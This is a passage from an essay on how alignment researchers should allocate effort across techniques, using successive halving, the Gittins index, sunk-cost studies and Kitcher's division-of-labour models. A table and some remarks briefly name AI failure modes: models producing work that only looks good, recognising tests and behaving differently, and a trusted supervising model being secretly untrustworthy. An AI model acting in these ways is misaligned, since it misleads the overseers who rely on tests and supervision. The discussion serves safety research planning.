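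The forecasts worked fairly well, but the forecasting method had to learn from some networks that had been trained to the end, which took a lot of computation. With the same amount of computation, Lin and colleagues got better results by ranking networks on current performance and training more of them to the end. When they kept at least 32 of the 256 networks, the best one was among them in all 100 trials. Forecasts might be worth using if a team already has complete training curves from earlier work.

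These were small variations on known designs, all trained on the same data, so their early results probably predict their final results better than a new alignment technique's would. The checker team can still borrow two precautions. It can delay the first cut, as Lin and colleagues did until 10% of training was over. It can also keep more versions than seems necessary, reserving a place or two for versions whose scores are low but rising quickly.

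The Gittins index is a method for a slightly different problem, in which a team can investigate options one at a time and go back to an earlier one if the others turn out worse. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with three boxes. One is open and contains a prize of 10. Opening either of the others costs 1. Box A has a 50% chance of containing 14, and box B has a 20% chance of containing 18. Each is otherwise empty. The player can open as many boxes as they like but keep only one prize.

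The player should open box B, the long shot, before box A, because they can still fall back on A, or on the 10. Opening B first gives 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for opening A first and B only if A is empty. This is true even though opening just one box and then stopping would gain more on average with A (1) than with B (0.6).

The Gittins index finds this order without comparing every possible plan. For each box, it is the size of the guaranteed prize that would make opening the box just barely not worth the cost. If G is that prize, then for box A

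0.5 × (14 − G) = 1, so G = 12

and for box B

0.2 × (18 − G) = 1, so G = 13

The player opens the box with the highest index, and stops when the best prize already found is larger than every remaining index. By the same reasoning, the checker project, with its test, has an index of about 5.6. If the team already has another method worth more than that, and can use only one of the two, it should not run the test.

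Most of the assumptions behind this rule don't hold in research. A research team has to guess the odds, which the player knows exactly for each box. The boxes are independent, but a better set of planted errors would help several projects at once. Developers can also use several safeguards together, while the player keeps only one prize. And a neglected technique may improve as models do or become obsolete, whereas a closed box stays the same until somebody opens it. Scully and Terenin accept that the index gives the best possible answer only for a limited class of problems, though it often does well outside that class. For a research team, it is mainly useful as a reminder that an unlikely project with a large payoff can be worth exploring early if doing so takes little time or money and the team has something to fall back on.

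### When waiting pays

Successive halving drops candidates permanently. *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) describes freeze-thaw optimisation, in which a program pauses the training of weak candidates and resumes it if they look promising again. A team that sets a technique aside does the same, and falling costs are one reason to pause.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports research by Epoch AI on the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

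The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. So waiting saves a team the most when its plan depends on something that only the newest and most expensive models can do, and much less when models have been able to do it for years.

These figures cover the cost of running models on test questions. Training a checker may get cheaper at a different rate, and the experts' time needed to confirm errors won't get cheaper. A reader of the post argued that the cost of finished, trustworthy work falls more slowly because it includes retries and a person to approve the result.

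Suppose 8 of the 10 that the checker would cost is for running models and 2 is for people. After a year the total would be about 2.6. If success would then be worth only 14, because the checker would arrive later, waiting a year and continuing without a test is worth

0.4 × 14 − 2.6 = 3.0

This is better than testing now, which is worth 2. But if the people who understand the checker leave during that year and the chance of success drops to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.2, or at most 1.8 if the test requires no resources. Testing now is then the better choice.

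Organisations do lose expertise this way. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons no longer knew how to make a material it needed to refurbish an old warhead. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. A team that sets a technique aside can reduce this risk by keeping working code, the test documents, and notes on what failed.

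Waiting can also mean that a technique is ready too late to be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It also thinks there is a real chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work, will arrive in two to five years, so it especially values work that would be useful by then. A team that shares this view should give much less weight to a technique that needs six years than to one that needs two.

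The same team does recommend waiting in one situation, when today's models offer only very poor proxy tasks. For example, Anthropic's work on test awareness depended on a model that showed it as strongly as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier researchers would have had to study a much weaker version of the problem or create an artificial one.

### Money already spent

Suppose the team has already spent 15 on the checker when it makes these calculations. The 15 is a sunk cost. The team can't get it back whatever it decides, so it should affect the choice only through what the team has learned and how much work is left. In practice people find sunk costs hard to ignore.

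In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just released one that was faster and cheaper to run. When the project was described as 90% complete, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the last million dollars of the research budget on finishing it. In another group, only 10 of 60 chose to spend their last million on starting such a project.

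Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money, in which season-ticket buyers at a university theatre paid either the full $15 or a randomly chosen lower price. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about four of the five plays, and those with discounts went to a little over three. In the second half there was no significant difference, so the effect of having paid more may wear off.

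People are more likely to keep investing in a failing project if they made the original decision to fund it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Some had already chosen one division to invest in, and others learned that a previous manager had chosen it. When that division then did badly, the students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million of the $20 million available. Every other group gave less than $10 million on average. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

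The participants were mostly students making imaginary decisions in a few minutes. A research group has more time and more people to object, but it also has careers and reputations at stake, which could make escalation stronger.

A team can also overspend while ignoring sunk costs. Suppose success is worth 20 units of effort to a team, and it estimates that spending 10 more units will give it a 90% chance of succeeding. The expected gain from continuing is 8 units (0.9 × 20 − 10), so it continues. After spending the 10, it finds that it needs another 10, with the same chance of success, so it continues again. After three such rounds it has spent 30 units pursuing something worth 20, although each decision was correct given its estimates at the time. The mistake was to believe the third estimate after the first two had been wrong. A team that has twice been wrong about being nearly finished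 should base its next forecast on that record.

Setting a limit beforehand seems to help. In a 1992 laboratory study, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation. One of the most effective was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the results fell short of it. Another was to judge people by how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Judging people this way suits research, since a team that stops a project for good reasons will sometimes turn out to have been wrong.

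### A written commitment

The checker team can write all this on one page before it tests the 100-billion-parameter version. The two main fitted curves predict miss rates of about 34% and 38% at that size, so a threshold of 36% falls midway between them.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding honest mistakes. A failure here doesn't settle whether the checker is useful for anything else |
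| Measure | The share of 2,300 newly planted errors that the checker misses, half of them arithmetic slips and half invalid arguments |
| Baseline | The same model, simply asked to list errors, with equal care over the prompt |
| Budget and date | One month of the team's time, with a decision on 1 March 2027 |
| Continue | The miss rate is 35% or lower |
| Test again | The miss rate is between 35% and 37%. The team trains the checker once more with a new random seed and decides by 1 April, continuing if the average is 36% or lower and otherwise setting the checker aside |
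| Set aside | The miss rate is 37% or higher |
| Stop | The checker beats the baseline by less than 5 percentage points, whatever its miss rate |
| Reopen | A new model, simply asked, misses 60% or fewer of the invalid arguments, or the cost of the test falls to a tenth |
| Checks | One named person spends a day on the reopening conditions every six months, and the team closes the project after four checks |
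| Decision-maker | A researcher who did not propose the checker or work on it |

The team allows one repeat because a result near the threshold could easily be due to chance. It rules out a second in advance because it could always find a reason to run another. The team doesn't need a separate threshold for invalid arguments, because the checker can't reach 35% overall if it still misses 76% of them.

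The reopening conditions are events that somebody can look up or measure in a day. "If the field makes progress" would be useless as a condition, because some progress happens every month and people would disagree about whether it was enough. The team can still change the commitment if it learns something important, such as a fault in the test documents, but it should write down the change and the reason before anyone sees the results.

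## Dividing effort among several techniques

The checker team has made its decision as if nobody else were working on the problem. If every team made the same calculation from the same evidence, they might all choose the same technique and have no alternative if it failed.

### A poor choice for everyone can suit someone

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) tells a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only guesswork could have revealed this structure, so they still haven't found it.

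Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, seemingly rigorous calculations showed that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

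Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it does not fully explain such choices. As Kitcher points out, someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has little reason to pursue a theory that is probably false. They find a reason once they consider what their colleagues are already doing.

Suppose ten researchers can work on two methods, and it is enough for one of them to succeed. With n people, the first method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.6ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − 0.6ⁿ). Each extra person closes 40% of the remaining gap to the method's maximum, which is 60% for the first and 30% for the second. If the methods succeed or fail independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

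probability that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

| People on each method | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 9 and 1 | 59.4% | 12.0% | 64.3% |
| 8 and 2 | 59.0% | 19.2% | 66.9% |
| 7 and 3 | 58.3% | 23.5% | 68.1% |
| 6 and 4 | 57.2% | 26.1% | 68.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 55.3% | 27.7% | 67.7% |

The best plan puts four people on the second method, even though the first is twice as promising at every team size. The tenth person on the first method adds only about 0.2 percentage points to its chance of success. Moving that person to the second method raises the overall chance by 4.6 points.

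Kitcher used the same kind of curve but assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed. He found that dividing the work is worthwhile if enough people are available, if the methods respond quickly to extra people, or if they are about equally promising.

### How credit spreads researchers out

Usually nobody has the authority to assign all the researchers in a field. Kitcher showed that ambition can partly substitute for that authority. Suppose the researchers want a prize, and everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten on the first method, each has about a 6% chance, and the first to move to the second method would have a 12% chance. People keep moving until three have switched. A fourth would lower their chance from 8.3% to 6.5% by moving. So selfish researchers split seven to three, which is nearly as good as the best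 split.

This can fail if a method needs many people before it makes any progress. Kitcher's formula for such methods is p(3x² − 2x³), where p is the method's maximum chance of success and x is the number of people on it as a share of the number needed to reach that maximum. Suppose there are 100 researchers, each method needs 30, and the maximum chances are still 60% and 30%. If everyone is on the first method, each person has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. Someone who moves alone to the second method has a 0.1% chance, so nobody moves. But if a laboratory head moves eight people at once, each of them has a 0.66% chance, and others then gain by following. Kitcher concluded that a few laboratory heads with the power to redirect their staff can make a field more flexible.

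In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that this custom allocates effort efficiently when a second success would benefit society little. According to Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Strevens argues that the custom draws more people to the stronger approach than rewarding every approach according to its expected value would.

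In the ten-person example, that extra pull lowers the overall chance of success. Assuming each method is equally likely to have been first when both succeed, the researchers settle at eight and two, and the chance is 66.9% instead of 68.1%. Other numbers would favour Strevens. Michael Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a broader criticism he made with Ryan Muldoon. They argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the models behave.

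Strevens's condition also fits alignment badly. A second working safeguard is valuable even if it arrives a year after the first, because developers can use both, and each may catch what the other misses.

Romero objects that the first result may be wrong. Only about 39% of the findings in a large psychology project held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The biotechnology company Amgen could confirm just 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other scientists had cited the unconfirmed ones about as often as the rest. When credit goes to whoever publishes first, few people have a reason to check the results. Alignment also needs people to do this checking. For example, contrast-consistent search looked promising for a year, until a different group tested whether it was really finding truth. A plan for dividing researchers among techniques should therefore reserve some researchers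 for testing other people's methods.

### When both methods share an assumption

The gain from splitting up shrinks if the same discovery could sink both methods. Suppose both depend on an assumption that holds with probability s, and are independent apart from that. If each method's own chance of success stays the same as before, then

probability that at least one succeeds = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂/s

The smaller s is, the more often the two methods succeed together and fail together.

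| Chance that the shared assumption holds | All ten on the first method | Best split | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59.6% | 6 and 4 | 68.4% |
| 80% | 59.6% | 7 and 3 | 64.7% |
| 70% | 59.6% | 7 and 3 | 62.2% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 10 and 0 | 59.6% |

In the last row, the first method is almost certain to work if the assumption holds and certain to fail if it doesn't. The second method could help only if the assumption holds, and in that case the first will almost certainly succeed without it, so no effort should go to the second.

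The method least likely to succeed on its own can then be the better one to combine with the first. Suppose s is 70% and a third method has a maximum chance of only 20%, but does not need the assumption. Putting seven people on the first method and three on the third gives a 64.9% chance of at least one success, compared with 62.2% for the best split between the first and second.

Several alignment techniques that look different share assumptions of this kind.

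| Assumption | Techniques that rely on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgments have no consistent errors that a model can exploit | Feedback training, debate with human judges, critics trained on human rankings | Models learn to produce work that only looks good |
| Important properties correspond to directions in a model's activations | Linear probes, sparse autoencoders, many steering methods | No direction captures an intention to deceive |
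| Failures made for a test resemble real ones | Checkers trained on planted errors, audits of models trained to misbehave | Real failures are of kinds nobody thought to create |
| Models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere | Most behavioural tests, and training methods chosen by their test scores | Models recognise the tests |
| A weaker model can supervise a somewhat stronger one | Oversight in stages, debate with model judges | Capability jumps, or the trusted model is secretly untrustworthy |

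By this table, a laboratory that divides its staff between probes and sparse autoencoders is less diversified than one that divides them between probes and debate. Dung and Mai looked for overlap among seven alignment techniques by comparing them against seven ways they could fail, and they recommend keeping some methods in reserve. Nobody can measure s for most of these assumptions, but a team can still ask of any two techniques whether one plausible discovery would make it give up both.

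### Sharing results too quickly

A field that starts out with its effort well divided among techniques may not stay that way. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) concludes that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

In Zollman's model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old rate, but think the new one could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, then updates their belief about the new treatment using their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with. Patients on the old treatment provide no information about the new one. If an unlucky run of results convinces every doctor that the new treatment is worse, they all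 stop using it and never discover the mistake.

When all the doctors share everything, one unlucky run can mislead all of them. When each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some are likely to keep using the new treatment long enough to correct the mistake. A group of ten doctors reached the better treatment about 89% of the time with full sharing and about 97% of the time when each shared with two neighbours.

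*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated these simulations with many other settings. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, limited sharing improved reliability by less than two percentage points. At 52.5% and above, limited sharing made no difference. Larger groups also gained little. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, limited sharing raised reliability from 99.12% to 100%, but the group took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree instead of 20. The benefit was largest when there were few doctors, each round produced little data, and the two treatments were nearly equal.

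Zollman now largely accepts this. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he concludes that a variety of approaches helps mainly on difficult problems, and that some ways of preserving that variety slow agreement or divide a community into opposing camps. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups of people search for a good solution.

The best-known historical example of harm from too much sharing has become doubtful. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, using a method unsuited to detecting the kind that causes most ulcers. Philosophers, including Zollman, have argued that researchers neglected the correct theory, that bacteria cause most ulcers, for some 30 years because Palmer's study was so widely influential. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history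 of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. They also think other historical examples of such harm may be hard to find.

Alignment research does resemble the difficult cases. Few people work on each technique, tests are often small and noisy, and a new method may be only slightly better or worse than its rival. A single well-publicised negative result could therefore end work on a technique too early. Withholding results would be a bad remedy, because it deprives researchers of data when they already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest instead that some researchers keep investigating an option that currently looks worse, and that the field demand more data before it accepts or rejects a method. In a related model, full sharing worked better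 than limited sharing once researchers tried the less favoured option 35% of the time.

Automated research provides a little direct evidence. AI agents working on weak-to-strong training did better when they were given different starting suggestions, and sharing results seemed to help agents working on sycophancy. Together, these findings support giving people different starting points and then letting them share everything.

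### How alignment research is divided now

The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a survey published on LessWrong, lists dozens of research agendas. They include interpretability, methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, plans to have AI systems do alignment research, and mathematical theory. So researchers are not all working on one method, but their work is less varied than the number of agendas suggests, because many agendas share the assumptions in the table above.

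Much of this division results from separate decisions by companies, universities and individual researchers. Funders can correct it by paying for work few people would otherwise choose. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. It invited proposals from many fields, including complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. Inviting proposals from many fields also made the fund less likely to back mainly approaches favoured by the institute's own staff, whose chief scientist at the time, Geoffrey Irving, had co-proposed debate.

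After a broad call for proposals, the funder still has to choose among them. If reviewers score each proposal separately and the funder picks those with the highest scores, it can fund several versions of one idea. To avoid this, the funder can choose the best proposal first, then ask how much each of the others would add to it.

### Quick and slow bets

Beliefs about how much time is left also affect the best division. Suppose the ten researchers can work on a slow method with a maximum 60% chance of success or a quick one with a maximum 30% chance. The quick method will be ready in time, but the slow one may not be. The best split depends on how likely the slow method is to be ready and how fast returns diminish as more people join.

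| Chance of enough time for the slow method | Best split if each person closes 40% of the remaining gap | Best split if each person closes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 slow, 4 quick | 10 slow |
| 50% | 5 slow, 5 quick | 5 slow, 5 quick |
| 20% | 4 slow, 6 quick | 10 quick |

In the middle column, a large change in beliefs about the deadline moves only two people from one method to the other. The first few researchers on each method achieve most of what it can offer, so it makes sense to assign a few to each. In the last column, the same change moves everyone, because ten people are too few to achieve all that even one method can offer.

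People who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive may still agree on how a large field should divide its effort, even if they disagree completely about what one small team should do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives extra weight to work that would be useful soon, which is reasonable for one team. But if every team did the same, the field might have nothing ready for AGI that arrives in fifteen years.

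Slow work also has to start early. If a field spends five years on quick methods and then learns that it has ten more, it can't get back the time it could have spent on slow ones. Automated research may weaken this argument, but mainly for work in which agents can measure their own progress.

### Does the field over-invest in popular methods?

A popular method comes with working code, standard tests, experienced supervisors and reviewers who understand it, so a new researcher can publish sooner by joining it, whether or not one more person would be useful there. The run of new sparse autoencoder designs is a plausible example of too much effort going into one method.

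However, a method may be popular because it is promising, and neglected methods are often neglected for good reasons. A popular label can also cover varied work. "Interpretability" includes probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders, and the people working on them disagree about both aims and methods. Some work needs a critical mass of researchers, as in Kitcher's second formula, and a crowded topic is more likely to have someone who repeats other people's experiments. The field may even be spread too thinly. If its roughly 600 full-time researchers were divided evenly among 60 agendas, each would have ten people, who would also have to build their own tools and test one another's claims.

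We can't judge whether a method has too many researchers from their number alone, because it depends on how much the next person would add. In the ten-person example, a method with 60% of the researchers has the right number, and one with 90% has too many. The case that a method has too many is strongest where several groups are making small improvements to the same measure and nobody has tested whether those improvements matter. It is weakest where a technique is close to use and mainly needs replication and engineering. Sparse autoencoders in 2024 fit the first description well, but there is too little evidence to say the same of the whole field.

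The checker team can account for other groups by changing one number in its earlier calculation, the value of a working checker, which it set at 20 months of its time. Suppose another group has a 50% chance of building an equally good checker by the same date, and a second checker would add nothing. The team's success is then worth only 10 months to the field. Finishing the checker would also take 10 months, so even a positive test result would not justify continuing. If both checkers depend on the same assumption, success is worth even less, because the team's checker will tend to work in the same cases as the other group's.
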